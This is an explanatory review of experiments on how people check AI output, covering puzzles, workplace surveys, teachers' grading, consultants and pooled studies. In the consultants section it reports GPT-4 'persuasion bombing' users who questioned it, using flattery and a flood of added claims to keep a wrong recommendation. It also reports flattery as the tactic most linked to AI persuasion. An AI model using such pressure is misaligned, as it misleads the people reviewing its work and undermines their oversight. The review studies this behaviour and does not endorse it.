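Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven puzzles like the one about the bat and ball, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in a chat window beside the puzzle. Hidden instructions randomly made the AI give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one to each puzzle, with a short explanation each time.

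Study 1 tested 359 people in a university laboratory. The 121 who had no AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the AI got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% among people without AI, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

A correct AI thus raised accuracy by 25 points, and a faulty one lowered it by 14. If people behaved the same way whatever the AI's error rate, access to it would raise their average accuracy unless it was wrong on more than about 64% of puzzles. Even an AI that was wrong 60% of the time would then count as augmentation, although it would be less accurate than the people it was helping.

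Participants consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. This figure overstates the AI's influence, because its wrong answers were the intuitive ones. People without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed faulty advice would probably have made the same mistake alone. The 14-point drop is a better measure of the harm, although it is an average that includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

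People also rejected 7% of the AI's correct answers. Under the break-even formula for review, someone who rejects 20% of wrong answers and 7% of right ones improves on the AI's answers only if the AI is wrong more than about 27% of the time. The true threshold is a little higher because some people replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one.

Shaw and Nave also gave participants a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and a five-item questionnaire on need for cognition. People who scored higher on either did better on the puzzles where the AI was wrong, but apparently for different reasons. Those with higher fluid intelligence were less likely to follow a wrong answer after seeing it. Those with higher need for cognition consulted the AI less often, but when they did, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes. They may have done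 well mainly by working alone, which would not help an employer who needs someone to check the AI's drafts.

In Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. People followed wrong advice 72% of the time under this limit and 75% without it. Neither fluid intelligence nor need for cognition predicted whether people followed the AI. This seems to count against the result from Study 1, but the analysis appears to have combined right and wrong advice. A discerning person could follow the AI as often as anyone else and still do better by following it more often when it was right. People's general trust in AI did predict whether they followed it.

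In the pooled data, when people consulted the AI on a puzzle and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, gave the right answer 19.7% of the time and a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time.

Shaw and Nave found that need for cognition and fluid intelligence both predicted who would correct the AI. The odds of adopting the wrong answer rather than correcting it fell by 54% for each standard deviation of need for cognition and by 63% for each standard deviation of fluid intelligence (about one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above average). Trust in AI had a larger effect in the opposite direction, multiplying those odds by more than four.

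### Whether careful thinking is worth more with AI

Study 3 tested whether incentives and feedback would make people check more carefully. Of its 450 participants, 238 received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% among the other participants. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

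Many people evidently could reject wrong answers but had not been trying hard enough. The experiment introduced payment and feedback together, so it can't show which mattered more. Feedback may also have helped simply by revealing that the AI was unreliable. Even with both, people followed most of the wrong advice.

The table gives the share of puzzles that people got right in Studies 1 and 3.

| | Without AI | With a correct AI | With a faulty AI |
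|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In Study 3, payment and feedback gave randomly chosen participants a reason to think carefully, so the results also bear on whether careful thinking complements AI. Payment and feedback raised accuracy most on puzzles without AI, by about 22 points, compared with 15 points with a faulty AI and 12 or 13 points with a correct one. The pooled data from all three studies show the same order, with gains of 18.1, 14.4 and 9.8 points.

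This is the opposite of what we would see if care and AI were complements, since care would then add more with AI than without it. If care adds less with AI both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, then it adds less at any error rate. This is probably because a careless person can get the answer without thinking when the AI is right, and a wrong AI answer misleads some people who would otherwise have worked it out.

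The comparison is imprecise because each person in Study 3 answered only one puzzle without AI. It also concerns effort rather than lasting skill, which might have a different effect. More importantly, accuracy per puzzle doesn't account for how much work a person can do. An editor who used to write two reports a week and now checks ten AI drafts a week applies the same judgement to five times as many documents. That judgement could become more valuable even if it improves each document less than before.

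The model's age matters less here than in most AI research, because Shaw and Nave decided in advance when it would be wrong. However, people used to more accurate models might check even less. The puzzles are also much simpler than most office work. Each is short, and a careful person can solve it in a minute or two without specialist knowledge. Finding a false claim about tax law in a long memo takes more time and requires specialist knowledge.

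### Who checks AI output at work

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly to describe how they used it. Almost all used ChatGPT. They gave 936 usable examples and said they had thought critically in 59% of them.

Workers who were more confident in the AI again reported less critical thinking. For each additional point of confidence that the AI could do the task, on a five-point scale, the odds that a worker reported thinking critically fell by half. The odds rose by about 30% for each point of confidence in doing the task without AI, and by 36% for each point of confidence in evaluating the result. They were also 68% higher for each standard deviation increase in how much a worker generally reflected on their work.

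The workers' accounts help to explain these figures. A nurse checked a leaflet that ChatGPT had written for newly diagnosed diabetes patients against her hospital's guidelines. A sales representative with a daily quota said that AI was there to save time and that there was little opportunity to think about the result. Another worker left checking to colleagues whose job it was. Fifty-eight participants said they had difficulty inspecting the AI's answers, for example because they did not know the subject well enough to tell whether an answer was right.

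Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the people who reported more critical thinking produced better work or caught more errors. People who see themselves as reflective may also be more likely to say they thought critically, whether or not they did. Checking less can also be sensible, since someone who skims an email because they trust ChatGPT to make it sound more polite may lose nothing by it. The survey is good evidence about when workers believe they are thinking critically, but it can't establish that critical thinking improves the result.

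### Skill with AI and the quality of the work

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) comes closer to showing that some people gain more from AI. Anand and Idan recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except a language model. On an exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 56% on average and the other group 48%.

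Students with greater "AI interaction competence", Anand and Idan's term for the ability to write precise prompts, filter and verify the answers, and refine the exchange, gained significantly more from ChatGPT. Students with better grades or more prior knowledge of the subject did not. We would expect this pattern if AI interaction competence complements AI, and verifying answers is close to the critical thinking that reviewers do.

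However, it is unclear what the competence measure captured. Anand and Idan list it among the students' self-assessments in a survey before the experiment, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour rather than asking students to assess it. The measure also combines prompting with verification, so a student who asked good questions could have scored well without checking the answers. The exam tested what students had learned about language models, not whether they had noticed ChatGPT's mistakes or could use it to produce better work.

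Another problem is that twenty students left the group without ChatGPT before the exam, compared with nine in the group with it. Anand and Idan take this as a sign that students valued ChatGPT, which is plausible, but the uneven dropout also means that the remaining students in the two groups may have differed in ability or motivation.

Anand and Idan also tried to help beginners who were using ChatGPT. One group, given a roadmap of topics to learn in a recommended order, averaged 45% in the exam, compared with 38% for beginners without it. The difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. The roadmap group's scores were less spread out, and the roadmap seemed to help beginners with low AI interaction competence most, though that result was equally uncertain. A group that had to study for an extra hour a day scored 37%, no better than the rest.

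If the roadmap result holds up, it suggests that a well-organised task can replace some of the skill people would otherwise need. Anand and Idan recommend 60 to 90 minutes of training in prompting and verification, but did not test such training.

A field experiment points to another skill, metacognition, which means monitoring and managing one's own thinking. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*, studied 250 employees of a Chinese technology consulting firm and gave a randomly chosen group of them access to ChatGPT for a working week. Supervisors who did not know the study's purpose rated the creativity of the employees' work. Outside reviewers rated the novelty and usefulness of the employees' written answers to a question about privacy in the digital workplace.

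Employees with ChatGPT did better on average, according to Tulane University, but the benefit was uneven. Rice Business' *Who Gets the Most Out of Generative AI?* reports that ChatGPT increased creativity only among employees who used metacognitive strategies, such as planning a task, tracking whether their approach was working and changing it if necessary.

The experiment randomised who received ChatGPT, but not who planned well. Employees rated their own strategies at the end of the week, and those whose work had gone well may have remembered being more organised than they were. The strategies might also reflect something else, such as interest in the job. Rice Business describes them as teachable and advises companies to invest in training, but the experiment did not include any. Creativity is also different from accuracy, since a consultant who notices that a line of thought is unproductive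 may produce a better idea without checking any facts.

### Education and the gain from AI

The most informative comparison of gains comes from Argentina. In late 2025, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a realistic office problem (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026). Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria, with a report containing text, a table and a figure, and had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

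Without AI, participants who had completed more than half of a university or other tertiary course outscored those with less education by 0.55 standard deviations. With AI, the gap was only 0.14 and could have been due to chance. The less educated group gained 1.24 standard deviations from using AI, and the more educated group gained 0.83. On average, less educated participants with AI scored well above more educated participants without it.

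AI therefore seemed to partly substitute for education more than complement it. Only 21% of the better educated reached the top score band even with AI, which counts against the most obvious alternative explanation, that they had less room to improve. An AI model graded the answers and might have favoured AI prose, but its scores agreed closely with those of two economics students who independently graded a tenth of the answers.

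The chat records show why the gap narrowed. The two groups asked the assistant for about the same amount of help, and 64% of people who used it pasted its full text into their answer. The less educated were ten percentage points more likely to do so. More educated users gave more detailed instructions and more often combined the AI's text with their own. Cruces and colleagues suggest that these habits help explain why a small gap remained, but people who use AI well may differ in other ways.

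Education is only a rough proxy for critical thinking. Participants also had little reason to distrust the assistant, which already had the report and could produce a strong answer. Those who asked it for help with most parts of the task did about equally well however long they spent. In work like this, better thinkers have little chance to outperform others because accepting the draft is usually a good decision.

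The time people spent on the task mattered more afterwards, when everyone had to explain the cause of the problem and answer questions without AI. Among those who had relied heavily on the assistant, people who had spent longer on the task scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher than those who had hurried. Some people had evidently submitted good answers that they did not understand well. This would matter at work if the boss asked a follow-up question or the same person had to defend the report to a client.

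Other studies have found the opposite. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which AI mainly benefited experienced developers, and a university debating competition in which stronger debaters gained more from it. In a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, AI business advice had no clear effect on average, because entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well gained and those who were struggling lost.

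The Kenyan result may be closest to what supporters of critical thinking have in mind. An entrepreneur who asks AI how to increase sales may get several reasonable suggestions and has to work out which would suit their shop and town. If choosing badly costs money, someone who judges advice poorly can end up worse off with AI than without any advice. But the successful entrepreneurs may also have had more cash or better premises, which would have made the same suggestions more profitable.

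### Teaching students to reason

Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan and OpenAI avoided much of this uncertainty by teaching a thinking skill to only some students. Their paper, *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026), reports a November 2025 trial with 1,053 first-year students of economics, management and finance. They randomly assigned whole classes to receive training in causal reasoning, access to GPT-4o through ChatGPT, both, or neither.

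The training was a short game in which students answered 12 questions about policies in an imaginary city, with examples and feedback. It taught them to set out a chain of cause and effect, explain the mechanism behind each link and state the conditions under which their claim would fail. The materials called these critical thinking skills. Students in the other classes answered questions about the same city without instruction or feedback.

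All the students then wrote about 180 words of advice on how Bocconi could make more of its graduates aware of its branded merchandise and willing to buy it. Three graders, drawn from 20 trained master's students, scored each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which group its author was in. Asirvatham and colleagues also had a newer model, GPT-5, assess the reasoning in the text and used automated analysis to compare the ideas.

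ChatGPT raised the average score by 0.86 points, from 2.09 in the group with neither training nor ChatGPT. Training alone did not raise scores and may have lowered them slightly. It also added nothing detectable to the effect of ChatGPT. In the table, "SD" means standard deviations, and the last column gives any effect of combining training with ChatGPT beyond their separate effects.

| Outcome | Training | ChatGPT | Extra effect of having both |
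|---|---|---|---|
| Graders' score | None, or slightly negative | +0.86 points | None detected |
| Explaining mechanisms | About +0.55 SD | None | Positive |
| Stating when a claim would fail | About +0.85 SD | None | About +0.20 SD |
| Coherent chain of reasoning | About +0.15 SD | About +0.45 SD | About +0.48 SD |
| Number of ideas | Small increase | More than +0.5 SD | Small increase |
| Variety of ideas within an answer | About +0.5 SD | Small increase | None |
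| Difference from other students' ideas | Increase | None detected | None detected |

The training clearly led students to explain more often why a proposal should work, and it made their ideas more varied and less like those of other students. Access to ChatGPT did not cancel these effects. The results are slightly weaker evidence of deeper thinking, because the trained students had just learned to include mechanisms and conditions, they were reminded to use those skills before writing, and GPT-5 then checked their work for the same features.

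OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes ChatGPT and the training as complementary. They were complementary in the everyday sense that each improved something different, and together they made the reasoning more coherent than their separate effects would predict. But there is no evidence in the graders' scores that they were complements in the economic sense, with each increasing the benefit of the other.

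The scoring rubric helps explain why. Graders gave marks for ways to make graduates aware of the merchandise, such as reunions, alumni groups and limited editions, and for ways to encourage purchases, such as easy ordering, discounts and loyalty schemes. They gave none for explaining why a tactic would work or when it would fail. A student who used 30 of the 180 words to warn that recent graduates might not be able to afford premium products had less room for another tactic that would earn marks. A manager deciding whether to pay for the campaign might have valued the warning more.

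Asirvatham and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Among otherwise similar answers, those that explained mechanisms more, included more conditions or had less conventional ideas tended to score lower. When the researchers controlled for such features, the slight negative effect of training disappeared. This analysis is weaker evidence than the trial because students chose what to put in their answers.

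The rubric does not fully explain why scores failed to rise, though. It gave marks for tactics that dealt with real obstacles, such as the difficulty of sending goods to graduates abroad. If the training had helped students identify those obstacles and choose better tactics, their scores could have risen even without marks for reasoning. That they did not is some evidence that a short lesson in reasoning does not improve the practical content of a novice's advice.

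The study could still have missed a small benefit. Three of the four groups contained only three classes each, so differences between classes could have hidden it. Graders also agreed much less about answers written without ChatGPT, which made differences between those answers harder to detect. In addition, answering 12 questions in a game is not equivalent to years of practice in judging arguments.

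The trial did not measure whether students caught ChatGPT's errors, because Asirvatham and colleagues planted no false claims and did not count the mistakes that students removed. They also did not have the graders score ChatGPT's own answer to the task, so the 0.86-point gain shows augmentation but not whether the students improved on what ChatGPT would have written alone. Training designed for checking AI might work better than general lessons in causal reasoning.

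So far, the best-supported benefit of strong critical thinking is some resistance to bad advice on problems people can solve themselves, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. There is little evidence that it improves AI-assisted work, and the only one of these trials that taught a reasoning skill found no improvement in scores. An employer who selected staff with a reasoning test might get people who accept fewer plausible mistakes, but would not necessarily get better drafts. Those staff may also still accept bad advice on subjects they do not know.

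## How often reviewers catch AI errors, and whether expertise helps

People who review AI output catch most simple slips, such as a wrong digit, but miss most errors that require understanding the subject to recognise. This suggests that domain expertise should help, and there is some evidence that it does. However, experts in experiments still missed a large share of the errors.

### Checking figures in company reports

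Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. (Scope 3 emissions are those from a company's supply chain, excluding its electricity supply.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without using an AI, and included the kinds of error that language models had made on similar tables. They scored only the answers for the last seven tables, where four of the statements were wrong.

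Participants flagged 82% of the figures with slips such as a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or scope. They flagged only 31% when they had to apply the rules for a valid figure, such as the rule that it must cover the whole company, even though those rules appeared on every screen. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure from BlackBerry's report, because recognising that it was right required knowing about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

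These detection rates are upper limits on the catch rate, because participants got credit for flagging a wrong figure even if they could not have supplied the right one.

The average catch rate also depends heavily on the mix of errors. If an AI made 100 errors, 80 of them wrong digits and 20 of them broken rules, reviewers like these would flag about 72. If 20 were wrong digits and 80 were broken rules, they would flag about 41. A better model that no longer misreads digits could therefore lower the catch rate even if its reviewers were just as careful.

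Beck and colleagues also made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, to see whether early impressions would carry over, and found no meaningful difference in the later answers. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference either. Shaw and Nave's payments seemed to help, but they rewarded every correct answer and came with feedback. The difficult tables may also have been beyond Beck's participants, however hard they tried.

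The third test did have an effect. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they said a figure was wrong. They raised fewer objections, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical models. Beck and colleagues present this as a warning about making corrections laborious, but the extra typing apparently made people more reluctant to object without making them less accurate overall.

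Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with more negative views caught more errors and were more accurate overall. They also rejected more correct figures. Suspicion helps when four figures in seven are wrong, but an employer with a fairly accurate AI could get worse output by choosing sceptical reviewers.

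### Teachers and wrong marks

The participants in that experiment were online workers with no particular knowledge of emissions accounting. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested experts on a task from their own profession. They showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a piece of student work in their subject, with a checklist showing which of its five parts were correct. The work came with a mark of five out of ten, which the researchers attributed at random to either a human colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

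The suggested mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four of the five parts correct, which deserved eight, so the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw work with only one part correct, which deserved two, so the suggestion was too lenient.

Goulas and colleagues measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one in either direction. If the fair mark is eight, a teacher who gives six or ten has a gap of two. Anyone who left the suggested five unchanged had a gap of three. The last two columns below show how much of that three-point error the teachers removed on average, as a share.

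| Suggested mark | Gap, "colleague" | Gap, "AI" | Error removed, "colleague" | Error removed, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5, should be 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 54% | 47% |
| Too lenient (5, should be 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | 36% | 40% |

The teachers deferred more to the AI only when it was too harsh. The researchers' main result is that the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, but the raw averages differ by only 0.2 points, or about 14%. The 22% comes from a comparison that adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as subject, region and usual leniency, and puts the difference at 0.3 points. For lenient marks, the difference between the labels was small enough to be due to chance.

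Most of the remaining error was unrelated to the AI label. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark still left uncorrected nearly half of the harsh error and almost two-thirds of the lenient one. Some may have been generous rather than careless, since a teacher might reasonably think that a student with one correct part in five deserves a mark above two. Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how they would have graded without one.

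Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." When the grading was harsh, the teachers' ratings of the grader's ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect.

The effect of the label is better established than this explanation for it. The researchers report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's in both cases, although by less when the mark was harsh, so a higher opinion of its ability can't explain why they deferred to it more. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, when some may have been justifying what they had just done.

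In Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), Megalokonomou says of the teachers, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant." This seems to conflict with Beck and colleagues' finding that sceptics caught more errors. But Beck and colleagues compared people who disliked AI with people who liked it, while Goulas and colleagues compared how teachers responded to an AI and to a colleague. Teachers as a group could distrust AI and still defer to it, even if the most distrustful deferred least.

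### Consultants misled by GPT-4

A checklist makes errors unusually easy to find. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, report a harder test from 2023 with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In one part, 373 consultants advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that seemed complete, and notes from interviews with company insiders that contained a clue to reading it correctly.

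The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4, then the most capable model available, would get it wrong unless the user guided it well. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that the model processed the figures correctly but missed the clue. One group worked without AI, another could use GPT-4, and a third could use GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on effective prompting. Graders who did not know the right answer scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was.

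| Group | Right answer | Average time | Coherence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting guidance | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

About one in six consultants who would otherwise have been right got the answer wrong when they had access to GPT-4. Among those who also had the guidance, the figure was about three in ten. These are net figures, since the AI may also have helped a few people. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups was not significant at the 5% level, but there was no sign that the guidance protected consultants. It taught them how to use the tool, which may have made them more willing to rely on it.

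The experiment shows that capable people can do worse with a faulty AI on a problem that most of them can solve alone. The results do not show how often the consultants caught GPT-4's errors, because some may have solved the case without asking it for an answer. They are also weak evidence of how often AI misleads consultants in general, because the researchers tested a single task, chosen because the model would struggle with it. A model from late 2026 might well find the clue.

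Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues analysed the conversations of 72 consultants who did question GPT-4's recommendation to check it, as Walsh describes in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. The model first added statistics and other information to support the recommendation. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but kept the same recommendation. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and attempts at rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

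MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that the model also produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis. A consultant who asked whether the answer was right could therefore end up with more claims to check.

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study included 244 consultants, which matches the two GPT-4 groups. If the 72 were the only ones who questioned the model, more than two-thirds of the consultants never did, although they may have checked its advice against the spreadsheet and notes instead.

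The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the study used a 2023 model, and he doubts that the business case has a correct answer. The second objection is weak, because the researchers built the case around a clue that settles the question, and 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the intended answer. The first is stronger, since newer models may respond differently when challenged. The study also had no comparison group using a less insistent model, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers GPT-4's rhetoric caused.

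A more agreeable model would not solve the problem, though. If it changes its answer whenever a user objects, it will drop right answers as well as wrong ones. Either way, asking a model whether it is sure is a poor check, because the reviewer learns how the model responds to pressure but nothing new about the company.

### Advice that is wrong again and again

The consultants saw GPT-4 fail on one case. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people become more careful when an AI keeps making mistakes. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers instructed some of the models to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue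 for the wrong one.

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust the accurate model more. It persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the model that was always wrong. Without that feedback, the accurate model persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, which was not a reliable difference. Participants could not tell from the conversations alone which kind of model they had.

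The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions. In a preliminary test, people got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. The participants therefore had little knowledge to check the advice against, and a good explanation of a wrong answer can sound just like a good explanation of a right one. A tax specialist reviewing a tax memo has more knowledge to use. But a reviewer at work is often in the same position as the group without feedback, because a missed error may go unnoticed for months or forever.

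When reviewers can't judge an answer, they should say so and pass it to someone who can. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that AI makes people much less likely to admit they don't know. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got these questions wrong. In some experiments, they instead saw wrong answers that the researchers had prepared in advance.

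In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a later experiment, participants without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly and rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100. With AI, they answered 10% correctly and rated their confidence at 76. When each right answer earned ten cents and each wrong one cost ten cents, people with AI got 17% right, still about half as many as people without it.

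Film trivia is very different from office work, and the researchers chose questions that the model would fail. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered them correctly, although all three tested failed the hardest question. But many people without AI recognised that they didn't know the answer, while few did when a confident AI answer was available. A manager who relies on staff to refer difficult cases upwards may therefore see fewer referrals after introducing AI, even if staff are no better at resolving those cases.

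### Why reviewers miss errors

To catch an error, a reviewer must decide to examine the passage closely, form their own view of it, notice that the AI's text differs, find out which is right and reject the AI's version. If a reviewer succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and failures at different steps are unrelated, they will catch only about 59% of errors. So even careful, competent reviewers may catch only a moderate share of errors.

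When errors are rare, reviewers have less reason to check thoroughly. Suppose a thorough check takes ten minutes and always finds the error if there is one. If one draft in five has an error, the reviewer finds one for every 50 minutes of checking, but if only one in a hundred does, finding one takes almost 17 hours. A reviewer who has found nothing all week has good reason to start skimming, and won't notice that skimming misses errors, because a draft with a missed error looks the same as a correct one.

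Errors were much more common in the experiments described here than in ordinary work, where catch rates may therefore be lower. Beck and colleagues found that three correct figures at the start did not make people less careful, but this is weak evidence of how months of correct drafts would affect them.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting value, affects the second step. Goulas and colleagues report that the teachers in their study anchored strongly on the suggested mark. If four of an answer's five parts are correct, a teacher marking from scratch can count them and give it eight out of ten, while a teacher who starts from a suggested five may raise it to six or seven and stop when the mark looks reasonable. Similarly, an editor may improve every paragraph of a drafted report without asking whether it should recommend something else.

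Fluent writing makes an error harder to notice, both for the consultant using AI and for the next reviewer. In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment, wrong recommendations from consultants with GPT-4 scored about seven out of ten for coherence, after statistical adjustment. Right recommendations from consultants without AI scored about six. A senior partner who judged the two by the quality of the argument would tend to choose the wrong one.

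A reviewer who doubts an AI's output must then check it, which can take almost as long as doing the work. In the brand case, this meant going back to the interview notes. Consultants with GPT-4 finished seven to 11 minutes sooner than those without it, probably partly because they spent less time reading those notes. Questioning the model was quicker than checking the notes, but it only produced more text from the same model.

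Trust in the AI matters most when the reviewer can't resolve a doubt about its answer. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer is right 80% of the time, each question has two possible answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI will be right more than four times out of five. A sensible reviewer who has no time to investigate should therefore always defer to the AI, and will catch none of its errors. Deferring in this situation isn't a sign of poor critical thinking. To catch the errors, the reviewer needs new information, such as a source document, which thinking harder about the draft may not provide.

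People also trust AI for worse reasons. Jones and colleagues found that participants relied heavily on the AI from the start and lost trust only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. In one of their experiments, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. People with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best, which fits Shaw and Nave's results.

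### Whether domain expertise protects

Experts could catch more errors than other people and still miss too many for their review to be a reliable safeguard. The evidence that they catch more is reasonable but mostly indirect. Beck and colleagues' participants did well when they only had to check a figure against a table and badly when they had to understand what the figure meant. An emissions accountant would presumably have known why BlackBerry's figure was right, but the researchers did not test any. None of the experiments in this section had experts and non-experts review the same AI output.

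Jones and colleagues found that true arguments were more persuasive than false ones among participants who were already very confident in their answers, but not among less confident participants. This gives some support to the idea that expertise helps, because experts more often have good grounds for confidence and so may be better at resisting a persuasive falsehood. However, plenty of people are confident without being experts.

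The consultants' results also suggest that experience and ability help. In the brand case, people who had solved a similar problem before were about 11 percentage points more likely to be right, and consultants with less time at the firm were about 12 points less likely to be right. Access to GPT-4 lowered accuracy by 14 points, or by about 25 with the prompting guidance. The figures for experience and ability combine people with and without AI, so they do not establish that experience makes people less likely to follow a misleading AI, and may only show that better consultants are better at solving cases.

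The teachers' results are less encouraging, with no sign that expertise protected them. The AI label increased the gap for harsh marks most clearly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the uncertainty ranges for some of the groups overlap. Years of teaching made no significant difference. A master's degree is also a poor measure of skill at marking, so the results do not establish that expertise makes people more gullible.

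Whether experts catch enough errors depends on how often the AI is wrong and how many errors an organisation can tolerate. If an AI makes errors in 50 of every 1,000 documents and the organisation can accept five, its reviewers need to catch at least 90% of the errors, even if they add no new ones. The radiologists in the knee-scan study caught 66%. At that rate, 17 of the 50 errors would remain, plus any the reviewers introduced. The experts in the *EduPanel* study of teaching videos flagged only 44% of errors.

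None of the groups described here, including the online workers who looked for wrong digits, caught 90% of the errors. The tasks differ too much to rank the reviewers fairly, and experts with plenty of time to check familiar documents might do better. An organisation that needs a 90% catch rate would have to measure its own reviewers, because job titles and qualifications are not good evidence that they reach it.

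Experts can also fail by trusting AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Such experts may reject some of the AI's errors only because they reject much of its output, including correct answers.

Expertise helps only with errors that people miss because they lack knowledge. Beck and colleagues' participants often missed the rule-based errors because they did not understand emissions accounting well enough, and an expert could reasonably be expected to do better. The teachers had a checklist with all the information they needed to work out the fair mark, yet on average they corrected only about half of the harsh error and less of the lenient one. More subject knowledge would not have changed what they saw, which was four correct answers out of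 five.

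## Whether reviewed output is better than AI working alone

On average across many experiments, giving a person the final say makes the result worse than the AI's own when the AI is better at the task than the person, but the two together do better than either alone when the person is better. Recent studies of what people do with good AI output suggest that the losses come more from people failing to use it than from damaging it.

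### What pooled experiments show

A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to human review.

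The experiments used different measures, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each difference to a common scale, Hedges' *g*. This is the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a *g* of 0.5 means a five-point difference.

People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, or 6.4 points on such a test. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23, or 2.3 points. The table shows how that second comparison varied.

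| Results included | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative and decision tasks was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines insight, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which AI does well. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, so they did not divide the work this way.

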